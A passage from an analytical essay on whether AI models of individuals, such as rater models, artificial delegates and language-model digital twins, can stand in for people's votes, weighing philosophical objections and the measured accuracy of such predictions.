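Suppose one of two options is better, and each of 23 voters has a 60% chance of picking it, independently of the others. A majority then picks it about 84% of the time. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority gets it right about 16% of the time. Combining votes strengthens whatever tendency the voters have, good or bad. The argument therefore assumes that there is a better answer, that people lean towards it, and that they do not all make the same mistakes.

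Surveys suggest that people often make the same mistakes. Ahlstrom-Vij reports work by the political scientist Scott Althaus, who estimated how Americans' answers to policy questions would change if they knew more about politics. The average change for an individual was 12.8 percentage points. If ignorance pushed people in random directions, these changes would nearly cancel in the total, but the total moved by an average of 6.5 points. Althaus inferred the changes by comparing well-informed and badly informed people from similar backgrounds, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between them. Even so, the total moved about half as much as individual answers did, which is much more than random errors would produce.

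The food charity's staff commonly made the mistake of assuming that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and one gave a recipient's need as much weight as travel time. A staff member wondered whether she had only been hearing from the people who complained. Staff also put much more weight on travel time than on most other features, and with 46% of the votes, they could together pull the result in that direction.

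Even where raters' mistakes cancel out, that is a reason to consult many people, which a real vote would also do. Models add their own errors to their raters' mistakes.

### Standing in for people who are absent

Illness, work or a missed email can keep people from a vote they wanted to cast, and the result then reflects only those who turned up. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* proposes giving each voter a program that votes for them only in the rounds they miss. Because each delegate represents only one person, it can't gain power by collecting many people's votes, as a human proxy can.

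The researchers studied groups that make a long series of decisions under rules meant to share out satisfaction over time. Absences can badly disrupt these rules. Under one of them, Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each round. The rule then deducts a total equal to the size of the whole group, split equally among the voters who approved of the winning option. If 10 out of 20 voters approved of it, each loses 2 and finishes the round 1 lower than before. The rule treats absent voters as approving of nothing, so it never deducts anything from them. Someone who misses the first ten rounds comes back with a weight of 11. If a delegate votes for them, the rule deducts weight for results they would probably have liked.

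To test the idea, the researchers simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Under the three voting rules designed for fairness, absences made voters wait longer for a result they approved of. Under two of those rules, absences also made influence less equal. When delegates voted for absent voters, both measures were usually close to their levels under full attendance. This was no longer true once voters missed more than half the rounds, because the delegates had too few past votes to learn from.

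The simulated voters were easy to predict. They approved an option if a weighted sum of its features, plus a little noise, passed a threshold, and the delegates fitted a model of the same form. The voters' weights never changed, and the voters never talked to one another. The researchers acknowledge these simplifications. Their experiment shows that good predictions would repair the voting rules, but it doesn't show that anyone can make such predictions about real people.

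They also measured whether delegates distorted decisions, but their standard was lenient. A decision passed if it matched either what the full group would have chosen or what the voters who were present would have chosen without delegates. A delegate that didn't change the result could therefore never fail.

The argument's main premise is that absent people would have wanted to vote. The researchers call it naive to assume that people who stay away have given up their say. That is a fair point about someone in hospital, but others stay away to protest or because they think they know too little, and a delegate that votes for them overrides their choice. The delegate cannot learn from past votes why someone is absent, though the person could explain if asked in advance.

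Still, this is the most modest proposal for predicted votes. People who turn up vote for themselves, so a delegate doesn't take a vote away from anyone willing and able to take part.

### Representation as producing the same outcome

The most ambitious argument rests on Jarrett and colleagues' definition of representation, under which a model represents a person if the decision is the same as it would have been had that person taken part. They start from the idea that a representative brings an absent person's preferences into the process, and ask what a model must get right to do that.

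An obvious requirement would be that the model behaves exactly as the person would in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues consider this too strict in one way, since a model that makes a person's point in different words has lost nothing that matters. In another way it is too lax, because a decision can take several steps, and small differences in behaviour can build up from one step to the next. They therefore compare final outcomes. Let $\pi^*$ stand for how the members of a group really behave, and $\tilde\pi$ for how the group behaves when models replace some or all of them. The gap between the two is

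$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim f(\tilde\pi,\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Bigr).$$

Here $\tau$ is a decision procedure, and $f$ gives the probability of each outcome $\omega$ under that procedure. $Q(\omega)$ lists how much each member would benefit from the outcome, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two averages. The maximum is the largest gap across the procedures and benefits under consideration. If it is zero, the models are perfect representatives.

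The strictness of this standard depends on which procedures the tester includes, because matching the group's outcome under a single voting rule doesn't guarantee that a model has represented any particular member. Suppose the only procedure is a majority vote, and Ana's model votes as Ben would while Ben's model votes as Ana would. The totals are the same as if Ana and Ben had voted, so the gap is zero even though each model voted for the other person's choice. Likewise, if five of seven people support an option, the model of a sixth can vote for anything without changing the result. The tester could catch both faults by adding a procedure in which the person being modeled decides alone, since the model would then have to choose as that person does.

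The same problem appeared in the experiment that accompanies the definition. Jarrett and colleagues used records from 1,662 small-group debates in the UK, run with the Habermas Machine, to train language models to write the participants' critiques of the machine's first draft. A model received the question, the participant's opinion and the draft, and had to respond as the participant would. The researchers tested the models on 462 people who were not in the training data, fed the models' critiques into the machine, and compared the revised statements with those it wrote from the real critiques.

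Participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell significantly when the models had no special training, but little or not at all when they were trained. A second measure used another language model to judge the statements. When only one person's critique came from a model, this measure rated the good and bad models about equally. The researchers suggest that this is because the machine tends to ignore critiques that differ sharply from the rest, so a poor representative could score well where the real person's critique would have been ignored too. When models replaced everybody, the better models scored noticeably higher.

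No participant judged the new statements. The agreement scores came from a model that predicts people's ratings, so one set of predictions served to check another. The task was also fairly easy, since every participant had just given an opinion on the same question. The language models were small by today's standards. Newer ones might do better, but both limitations would remain.

Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the most solid ground for calling anything a representative. They built their models to simulate groups and improve decision procedures, and say they are "not advocating for their deployment as substitutes for human accountability". Their definition can justify binding predicted votes only if representing someone means nothing more than producing the right outcome. Lawyers and members of parliament also answer to the people they represent, who can question or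 dismiss them, and the definition doesn't include this accountability.

### What people would want if they knew more

All four arguments treat the rater's own answer as the standard a model should meet. In Ahlstrom-Vij's *modelled democracy*, the government instead follows the preferences people would have if they were well informed about politics. Ahlstrom-Vij is responding to evidence that many voters know little about politics. Some philosophers would therefore restrict the vote to competent citizens, but Ahlstrom-Vij wants to include everyone.

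An election would take the form of long interviews. Every citizen would state their preferences, describe their background and answer factual questions, such as who holds a certain office. A statistical model would then estimate how the chance of supporting each option depends on knowledge and background. To get the result, officials would raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leave the rest of each profile alone, and average the predictions:

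$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\bigl(a+b\,k_{\max}+c\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

In this formula, $k_{\max}$ is the top knowledge score and $d_i$ describes person $i$'s background, including age, income, religion and party. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the same for everyone, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability.

Ahlstrom-Vij illustrates the method with a 2017 survey that asked people in Britain how they had voted in the referendum on leaving the European Union. Applying the method raised support for Remain from 49.4% to an estimated 54.5%. Remain got 48.1% in the referendum, so a shift of that size would have reversed the result.

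This is a different claim from the one behind virtual democracy, and evidence for one does little to support the other. If a rater model predicts Remain for someone who would vote Leave, it has made a mistake. In modelled democracy the same prediction may be what the system is meant to produce, so asking the person cannot show that it is wrong. The method also does not model each individual. Person $i$'s vote does not appear in the formula and only helps to set $a$, $b$ and $c$, along with everyone else's, so two neighbours with the same background who voted on opposite sides would receive identical predictions.

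Ahlstrom-Vij uses regret to argue that these predictions are the people's own preferences. A voter might support cutting immigration because they believe it will help the economy, and later learn that it hurts the economy. They would regret the choice more than if a stranger had made it. Ahlstrom-Vij concludes that the voter acted against what they really preferred all along, and that a person's real preferences are their informed ones.

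A simpler explanation for the regret is that people feel worse about their own mistakes than about a stranger's because they are responsible for them, whether or not they had a hidden preference for something else. The example is also unusually simple, because the voter has one goal and one false belief about how to reach it. Another voter might want less immigration for its own sake, and learning more about the economy need not change that. The statistical model cannot distinguish these two voters, because it has only their backgrounds and test scores.

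Ahlstrom-Vij calls the proposal "radical, controversial, and incomplete" and presents it as a pilot study. One objection is that the model might leave out an unknown factor that makes informed people differ from everyone else. The reply is that no electoral system can rule out every hidden bias, so ordinary elections would also fail if we demanded certainty. This answers a vague suspicion well, but it is weaker against modelling choices that are known to change the result. When Ahlstrom-Vij added a measure of authoritarian attitudes to the model, the shift towards Remain fell from 5.1 points to 2.5. Leaving out party and union membership instead raised it to 6.3. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging several reasonable models, but in a close election the result could then depend on who decides which models are reasonable.

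## The case that a prediction is not a vote

Most of the doubts raised so far are about error, and better models could remove them. A stricter view is that voting is something a person does, so no prediction has the authority of a vote, even if the models never err. Revel and Pénigaud defend a more moderate view, which rests on different premises and rejects predicted votes only where they are binding.

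### A flawless poll in place of an election

Suppose a country is due to hold an election on Sunday. On Saturday, a polling institute predicts what every citizen will do, including who will stay at home and who will spoil their ballot. The institute has never made a mistake, and everyone knows it. It predicts 52% for one candidate and 48% for the other. The government cancels the election, saves the expense and swears in the predicted winner.

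Under Jarrett and colleagues' definition of representation, which considers only outcomes, the citizens have lost nothing. Many people would still feel that something had gone wrong, but some of the likely reasons do not support the strict view. They may distrust the poll. In real life nobody could be sure it was flawless, because cancelling the election removes the only result to compare it with. That is a strong practical reason to hold elections, but the example assumes a flawless poll. People may also fear that officials would have kept power whatever the poll showed. We can exclude this too by supposing that the government would have accepted the other candidate just as readily.

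The remaining difference is that the citizens have done nothing to put the winner in office, even though different preferences among them would have produced a different winner. Philosophers of democracy distinguish between doing what people want and doing what people say, and on the strict view only the second is rule by the people.

In Asimov's story "Franchise", a computer's interview with one voter has replaced elections. The law obliges Norman Muller to serve as "Voter of the Year", and he is afraid that people will blame him for the result. Afterwards, he is proud that through him the citizens have "exercised once again their free, untrammeled franchise". But none of them has voted, and Muller himself never chose a candidate. This would be true even if the computer were right. Virtual democracy is less extreme because it models every rater, so every rater's views enter the count. On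 the strict view, though, the raters still haven't voted.

### What kind of act a vote is

Some acts change people's rights and duties only if someone performs them. A man who would have said "I do" but never did is not married, and someone who would have signed a lease but never did owes no rent under it. If voting is like this, the flawless poll shows how citizens would have voted, but the winner lacks the authority their votes would have given.

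The comparison is imperfect because a lease binds only the people who sign it, whereas an election result binds everyone, including those who stayed at home. The result's authority therefore can't come from each person's own act, and more plausibly comes from everyone having had an equal chance to act. This version of the strict view is easier to defend, and it rules out fewer uses of rater models. A club could let models vote only on behalf of members who miss a ballot, like the delegates described earlier, because every member would still have the chance to act. The flawless poll takes that chance away because citizens have nothing left to do by Saturday evening.

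Whether a prediction can count as a vote also depends on what a vote is. In *Voting and Democracy*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano separates this question from what voters aim at and what they ought to aim at. One common answer, he writes, is that voting consists in expressing a preference. The polling institute would already have everyone's vote if a vote were simply a preference, but on this view it has no votes, because nobody has expressed the preferences it has on file.

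In *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, the philosopher David Estlund argues that votes are statements about the common interest, not expressions of preference. He considers six ways of understanding "preference" and finds that none of them fits democratic voting. On this view, a rater model trained on what people like may predict the wrong thing. A volunteer who likes short drives might still say, if asked what is best for the city, that food should go to the poorest areas.

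A designer could fix this by training the models on people's statements about the common interest. The models would then forecast testimony, which courts do not accept. But a court that wanted only the truth, and knew the forecasts were perfect, would have little reason to refuse them. Likewise, if the purpose of voting is to find out what serves the common interest, perfect predictions provide the same information as the votes. Estlund's reading supports the strict view only if making the statement matters for some reason beyond the information it provides.

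### Equal power, participation and the chance to object

Democratic theorists disagree about what that further reason might be. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, bases the case for democracy on social equality, rather than on self-government, the value of civic engagement, or the claim "that it gives people what they want." If that is right, accurate models are no substitute for democracy, because what matters is whether some people have more power over common decisions than others, not whether those decisions satisfy people's preferences.

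A system that gives every model the same weight passes part of this test. But somebody has to choose the features, the voting rule and when the models vote, and that person has a power the raters lack.

Equality may not require voting, however. In *Replies*, Kolodny discusses people's complaint that their society's "material and symbolic frameworks" make them inferior. One remedy is to give everyone equal influence over these frameworks, and another is to change them so that they no longer give some people more power or authority than others. Under the flawless poll, no citizen has more influence than any other, because none does anything to influence the result. If inferiority is the only complaint, a machine that served everyone equally and nobody controlled might resolve it. Real systems have owners and operators, so in practice the objection from equality is an objection to the power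 those people hold.

Other theorists value democracy for its effect on citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry traces this idea to John Stuart Mill and Jean-Jacques Rousseau. People think more carefully when their choice makes a difference, and having to justify themselves to others makes them consider those people's interests. Predicted votes remove these occasions for thought and justification, even if every result stays the same.

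Building the models can provide some of the same benefit. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a practitioner describes people who at first wanted resources close to home but began to think about poverty rates once they compared pairs of options. That rethinking happens while the model is learning, whereas a voter has a reason to think again at every decision. How much is lost by replacing the voter with a model depends on the decision. People are unlikely to become better by ruling on 100 bread deliveries a day, but they may learn a lot from a referendum campaign.

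A third reason for wanting people to act is that acting lets them contest decisions. Revel and Pénigaud, citing the philosopher Cristina Lafont, write that citizens must have repeated opportunities to challenge earlier decisions in light of new information and claims. The losers of an election can try to persuade enough people to win the next one. In virtual democracy, persuasion changes the result only if the models learn from people's new judgments. A model trained last spring will keep producing votes that fit its rater's opinions at that time, even if the rater has since changed sides. The flawless poll would not have this defect, because it would register every change of mind. The need to let people contest decisions is therefore a strong reason to doubt real systems, but it does little to show that a perfect prediction is not enough.

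### A guide that does not bind

Revel and Pénigaud argue that a group has no definite will for a machine to discover, an objection that doesn't depend on the claim that a vote must be an act. For Rousseau, the *general will* was the outcome of a majority vote under certain conditions, and also the decision that each citizen would reach after due reflection. Long experience of deep conflicts over values and interests has made such a will hard to believe in. A further problem from voting theory is that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, as in the earlier example with seven voters.

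Secret and public ballots can also give different results, because a secret ballot protects voters from pressure and a public one makes them answerable for their choices. Neither result is more truly what the people want, so even perfect models of every individual would predict only the result of a particular voting procedure.

Revel and Pénigaud call such results "reasonable representations" of the collective will. These are interpretations that respond to real changes in opinion but may be wrong. Revel and Pénigaud compare them to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route.

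This argument defeats the claim that a group must obey its models because their predictions reveal what the group wants, but it does not by itself rule out making predicted votes binding. Election results also depend on the voting rule, and the losers still have to accept them. A group could adopt a Borda count over rater models as its official procedure without claiming that the count reveals what the group wants. Revel and Pénigaud need further reasons to reject that arrangement.

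Some of Revel and Pénigaud's arguments come from their account of what a good representation does. The *mirror criterion* requires that it let citizens recognise themselves as a group, and that individuals be seen and feel seen. The *reflective criterion* requires that people consider what they want in light of other people's conflicting values before anyone adds up their views. Revel and Pénigaud judge that opinion polls, Polis, Community Notes and generative social choice meet only the mirror criterion. They credit the Habermas Machine with meeting both, because participants criticise a draft and can revise their thoughts.

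Even a system meant only to reflect people's opinions can misrepresent them. Some platforms look for statements that people from opposing groups support, and treat these as representative. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans who all agree with one another and 100 Democrats who all agree with one another, except that one Republican and one Democrat share a few opinions that the other 198 people do not hold. A platform could present those opinions as common ground.

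Revel and Pénigaud propose an alternative they call an *AI Reflector*. A language model would ask users to explain their views, offer them contrary facts and other people's experiences, and then summarise where the group agrees and where it cannot. It would not have to predict anyone's vote. The summary would have democratic standing only if people judged that it made sense and accepted it as their own. Revel and Pénigaud concede that users might rely too much on the language model to form their opinions, and they rate the method as less interpretable than the Habermas Machine.

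Revel and Pénigaud's proposal fits a division of labour they take from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People discover problems and arguments in cafés, unions and newspapers, without having to decide anything. Parliaments and courts turn public opinion into binding decisions and justify them to citizens. Revel and Pénigaud place computed judgments on the informal side, where a bad summary can start an argument but has no legal force.

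Revel and Pénigaud also find an apparent match between government and people more worrying than a visible gap, because a gap leaves room for dispute. A government that could claim to embody perfectly what the people want could silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. After an ordinary election, the losing side can accept the count and still say that the majority was wrong.

Models of individuals could make this danger more personal. An official could tell a protester that the model of her had voted for the measure she was protesting against. Ahlstrom-Vij's modelled democracy would be especially open to this abuse, because the official could add that the protester would agree if she knew more. A more accurate model would make this reply harder to resist. But the danger comes from claiming to know people's minds, which a system need not do. If its operators publish its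 error rates and let raters dispute their predicted votes, a protest is evidence that the model may be wrong.

The remaining reasons concern binding use directly. Revel and Pénigaud argue that citizens need rules everyone can follow, and also need to know what to expect from those who govern, which requires someone who can explain the decisions consistently. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached a result. If people came to regard a system as wiser than themselves, nobody would feel qualified to overrule it, and their conditional permission would turn into blind deference.

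These arguments are weaker against simple systems. The food charity's rater models are short lists of weights, and anyone can check a Borda count by hand, so a participant could trace how a pantry ranked first. The charity would still need a person to answer for a bad decision, but it can appoint one, and the simple models would make that person's job easier.

### Disliking all the choices

Even people who cast real votes may have no way to say that the options are bad. Robertson and Salehi (2020) raise this objection to virtual democracy and similar methods in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*. Their example is San Francisco's system for assigning children to schools. Families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they wished, and an algorithm satisfied these rankings as efficiently as it could. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for more equal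 access and more diverse classrooms, but segregation got worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign it.

The families supplied the rankings themselves, so prediction error played no part in this failure. Part of the problem was that a ranking could not express everything families needed. Some families had no car and could not use a better school across the city without a bus route. No ranking of the existing schools could convey the African American Parent Advisory Council's request for high-quality programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities to get a good education.

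Satisfying the rankings was not enough either. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got their first choice, but many still went to under-served schools. According to Robertson and Salehi, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child in the city had got their first choice.

A rater at the food charity who compares two pantries has the same difficulty. She cannot suggest that the charity rent a cold store to keep food until a driver is free for a longer trip. Her model will therefore learn how she weighs distance against need, but not what she thinks about renting a store.

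Ordinary ballots have this defect too, since voters in a referendum choose between options that somebody else wrote. Revel and Pénigaud note that citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public meets to discuss a policy, also tend to inherit questions from their organisers. But voters can spoil the ballot paper, campaign for a different option or stand for office, and a very low turnout is a sign that people dislike the choice. A model trained on forced choices will rank whatever options it receives, so a rater who despises all of them adds as many points to a Borda count as one who would be happy with any.

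Designers can partly fix this. They can let raters answer "neither" and train the models to predict that answer. On Habermolt, the agents can already propose their own statements. Robertson and Salehi suggest that people could also state preferences about a system's rules, such as which groups of children get priority, and debate its design in public.

Giving people a way to reject the system itself is harder. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list the points in an AI system's development at which the people affected should have a say, starting with whether to build it at all. Rater models cannot settle that question for their raters, because anyone who doubts that models should vote has equal reason to doubt their vote on this. Bachmann and colleagues also propose that people decide democratically how much weight each group gets,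 for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice.

Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust when people have fairly equal power and resources, and they cite the food charity study in support. That example is questionable because the people who eat the food took no part. A better one comes from San Francisco, where in 2014 the school district was considering a proposal to give local students priority over students from under-served neighbourhoods. Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, presented simulations showing that this would make access less equal, and officials rejected the proposal. They used the simulations to inform their decision but still made it themselves, which is the kind of use the moderate view allows.

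### Decisions that people already leave to others

Defenders of predicted votes can reply that very few collective decisions involve an act by everyone they affect. Members of parliament pass laws that citizens never vote on, and a jury of 12 can convict someone in the name of a whole country. Governments also change their policies in response to polls of about a thousand people.

Citizens do choose their representatives, though, and can vote them out, but it's not obvious how far this justifies the representatives' power. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives important reasons to prefer representative government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but that it's hard to justify officials' wide discretion between elections by equality. A rater model is supposed to follow its rater and has no such discretion, so in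 one respect it may represent a citizen more closely than a politician does. That helps the case for predicted votes only if citizens have chosen to use the models and can dismiss them.

Juries and citizens' assemblies show that a few people can decide or advise on behalf of many. Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8 to 13% of people invited to an assembly accept. Those who attend hear evidence, argue with one another and take responsibility for what they propose. In a binding virtual democracy, no rater has to do any of this when a decision comes up. So although juries are a good precedent for leaving a decision to a small group, they are a poor precedent for a decision in which no member of the group takes part. Polls are no precedent for binding use either, because a government can ignore them.

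The reply is stronger where there was never a vote to replace. Before the food charity had any models, a dispatcher chose each recipient. Donors and pantries didn't vote, and the charity was entitled to decide where its drivers went. On the strict view, the only problem in this case is how the charity describes the system, because it would be false to say that the community had voted. The charity could truthfully say that it uses a ranking based on the community's judgments, and its right to use that ranking would come from its own authority over deliveries.

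The strict view therefore applies to decisions that get their authority from a vote, such as elections, referendums and ballots in a union or club. Predicted votes, however accurate, are not enough for these decisions unless the members have first authorised the models themselves. Mutual funds are a less clear case because fund managers already vote on investors' behalf, so Fulay and colleagues' proposal would not take a ballot away from anyone. But a fund that reported its predictions as investors' votes would mislead both the investors and the company.

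The moderate view applies to binding public decisions even where nobody calls the predictions votes. Under this view, it would be wrong for a city to let models divide up its housing budget with no official able to change the result, even if officials had previously made the decision without consulting anyone. It would be acceptable for a consultation platform to fill in missing votes, provided that officials could tell predicted votes from real ones and could still read the proposals that scored badly.

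The Habermas Machine combines both kinds of use. Participants rank the finalists themselves, so they make the final choice, as the strict view requires. But the models eliminate the other drafts first, and those eliminations are binding because participants cannot object to the loss of a draft they never saw.

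## How well models predict people on questions they never answered

The food charity's models correctly predicted an average of 83% of their raters' answers to new comparisons. But these comparisons described recipients by the same seven features as the old ones, so each rater had already shown how much every feature mattered to them. Prediction is much harder when a question depends on something the rater's earlier answers didn't cover.

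### A weight that past answers cannot reveal

Take the rater from the earlier example, whose model has weights for distance and need. Suppose the charity adds a third feature, which is 1 if a recipient mainly feeds children and 0 otherwise. None of the pairs this rater compared included such a recipient. To fit the weights, the program uses the difference in score between the two options in each pair, $X$ and $Z$:

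$$\beta\cdot(X-Z)=\beta_1(X_1-Z_1)+\beta_2(X_2-Z_2)+\beta_3(0-0).$$

The last term is zero whatever the value of $\beta_3$, so weights of −1, 0 and 1 for feeding children fit the rater's past choices equally well. More comparisons of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

Then a donation arrives that could go to a pantry or to a school breakfast club. On distance and need alone, the pantry scores 0.5 and the club scores 0. The model estimates the chance that this rater would pick the pantry as $\Phi(0.5-\beta_3)$, which is 93% if $\beta_3$ is −1, 69% if it is 0 and 31% if it is 1. The predicted vote therefore depends on $\beta_3$, and the rater has given no evidence about its value.

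The same thing happens when two features vary only together. If need rose in exact proportion to distance in every training pair, the rater's choices would show how they weigh the combination, but not either feature alone. The model could not predict how the rater would treat a nearby recipient in great need.

The program still has to use some value for $\beta_3$, and its designers decide which. Many fitting methods keep weights small unless the data say otherwise, which sets $\beta_3$ to 0 and treats feeding children as irrelevant. Designers can instead draw on other raters' answers. Suppose the weights of different raters vary around an average of $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and that $n$ relevant answers from this rater point to a weight of $b$ with variance $s^2/n$. The best estimate combines the two:

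$$\hat\beta_3=\frac{\dfrac{n}{s^2}\,b+\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\,\mu}{\dfrac{n}{s^2}+\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}}.$$

With many answers, this is close to $b$. With none, it equals $\mu$, so the model treats children's charities as the average rater does.

A better default is possible if opinions are correlated. If raters who care a lot about need also tend to favour children's charities, this rater's known weight on need is some evidence about $\beta_3$. Language models extrapolate in roughly this way. Their training gives them expectations about what people typically answer and which opinions tend to occur together, so they can produce a plausible answer to any question. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, describe the language model as supplying a Bayesian prior, which a person's data should shift towards that person.

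### How to read an accuracy figure

Researchers score predictions in two main ways. *Exact match* counts a prediction as right only if it is the answer the person gave. *Closeness* gives partial credit by dividing the distance between the two answers by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the exact match score is 0 but the closeness is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

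An accuracy figure means little without a baseline showing what a program could score knowing nothing about the raters. If people's answers are spread evenly over a scale, a program that always picks the midpoint scores 0.75 on closeness. For exact match, the chance level depends on the number of options, and guessing gets half of all yes-or-no votes right.

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, who each spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, and played games for real money. In the latest version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each participant. It receives various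 amounts of information about the person, but never their answer to the question it has to predict.

People do not always repeat their answers, so the researchers asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later. The rate at which people repeated their answers is the *test-retest consistency*, which many studies use as a benchmark. A model's accuracy divided by this rate is its *normalised accuracy*. The table shows exact matches on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

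| Source of the prediction | Exact matches | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap from the most common answer to the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 | – |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Twin with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
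| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Giving everybody the most common answer already scores 0.75 on normalised accuracy, so a twin's score can look better than it is. The last column shows how much of the gap between that baseline and a score of 1 each twin closes. The best twin, with a normalised accuracy of 0.92, closes two thirds of the gap, while the demographic twin, at 0.76, closes almost none of it.

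Twin-2K-500 is a public data set with 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Its creators reported that their models of these people, called twins, had an accuracy of 72% and a normalised accuracy of 88%. Peng and colleagues point out that the creators did not compare these twins with twins given only demographics, so the 88% does not show how much the personal answers contributed.

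*Correlation across people* measures whether the twins of people who give higher answers to a question also give higher answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics alone might both answer 3, while twins built from full personal data might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, so closeness is the same for both pairs, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. In the study's data on this question, adding personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while closeness rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

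Some studies instead report the correlation across one person's answers to different questions. This correlation is usually much higher, because most people rate certain things higher than others, and a twin can reproduce that pattern without any information about the individual. In Park and colleagues' personality test, the demographic twins' scores correlated at 0.73 with the real people's scores across five traits. Yet the twins' scores were off by an average of 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, no better than giving everyone the sample's average scores.

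The spread of answers also matters, because a group of twins that always give the typical answer will seem to agree far more than the people do, even though each twin may be right more often than not. Answers from Park and colleagues' demographic twins had 70% of the standard deviation of people's real answers, and answers from twins given interviews and survey answers had 87%. The polling organisation Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, says studies of AI-generated survey answers have generally found that such answers understate public disagreement.

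### New questions from a familiar survey

Most of the encouraging results come from twins that predict answers to held-out questions on subjects the people they model have already discussed. Park and colleagues' twins often had access to answers to closely related questions. For example, a twin with survey data might predict someone's opinion of sex before marriage using data that included that person's opinion of sex between young teenagers.

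The interview and the survey covered many of the same subjects, so the researchers removed 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something the interviewer had asked. They then had Claude read 200 of the transcripts and mark which answers to the remaining questions were stated or implied there. Claude marked 10.5% as stated and another 31% as implied. For instance, one participant mentioned being on disability for about 17 years, so their twin could infer that they had no supervisor at work. When the answer was neither stated nor implied, the interview twins still beat the demographic twins by five percentage points, compared with nine over all questions.

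This is probably the better guide to how well such twins would do in a vote, because the transcripts contained or implied the answer to 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but to only 26% of questions about political attitudes and votes.

Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the very questions it would have to predict. It matched 75.2% of answers, the best result in the study. When trained with demographics instead of the interviews and surveys, it matched only 62.2%, so its accuracy still depended heavily on the personal data. But this kind of training requires some people to have answered the question already. A virtual democracy could poll a sample of its raters on each new issue, though this would give up some of the convenience that made predicted votes attractive.

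Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins without a special interview. They used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has followed people in German households for 41 years, asking about their work, family, spending and use of time. They chose 500 participants, withheld their answers to 183 questions and built twins from the rest, using models that anyone can download. The best closeness was 78.8% and the best correlation across people was 0.590, which is high for this kind of study. Many of the panel's questions concern stable circumstances, which are easier to predict than opinions on a new proposal.

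More data of the same kind helped less and less. Kinzinger and Hartmann added survey answers in stages, beginning with the most informative, and the last quarter improved the twins only slightly. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The relevance of the data matters more than the amount. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave twins different selections of answers from Twin-2K-500 and had them take a personality test. Twins given only the answers most relevant to personality did almost as well as those given everything, and far better than those given only demographics. Similarly, in the breakfast club example, no number of comparisons helped unless some involved children.

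### Questions on a new subject

Peng and colleagues tested twins on subjects their data did not cover. They invited back the people whose answers make up Twin-2K-500 for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 given one person's entire record of more than 500 answers. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered 164 outcomes to compare.

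| What the prediction uses | Closeness | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The language model without personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Without knowing anything about the person, the language model came within 1.4 points of the 74.8% accuracy. The difference in accuracy between using the full record and using 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation did improve when the twins had the full record, so the extra answers contained some information about how people differ. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

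The full twins' answers were closer to the language model's default answers than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answers differed on average by 0.132 from those of a demographic twin, by 0.175 from those of the model without personal data, and by 0.252 from those of the actual person.

These numbers can be turned into a rough estimate for a vote. Suppose people's support for a motion follows a bell curve, half of them are in favour, and their twins' predicted support follows a similar curve with a correlation of $r$ between the two. The chance that a twin votes the same way as its human is then

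$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

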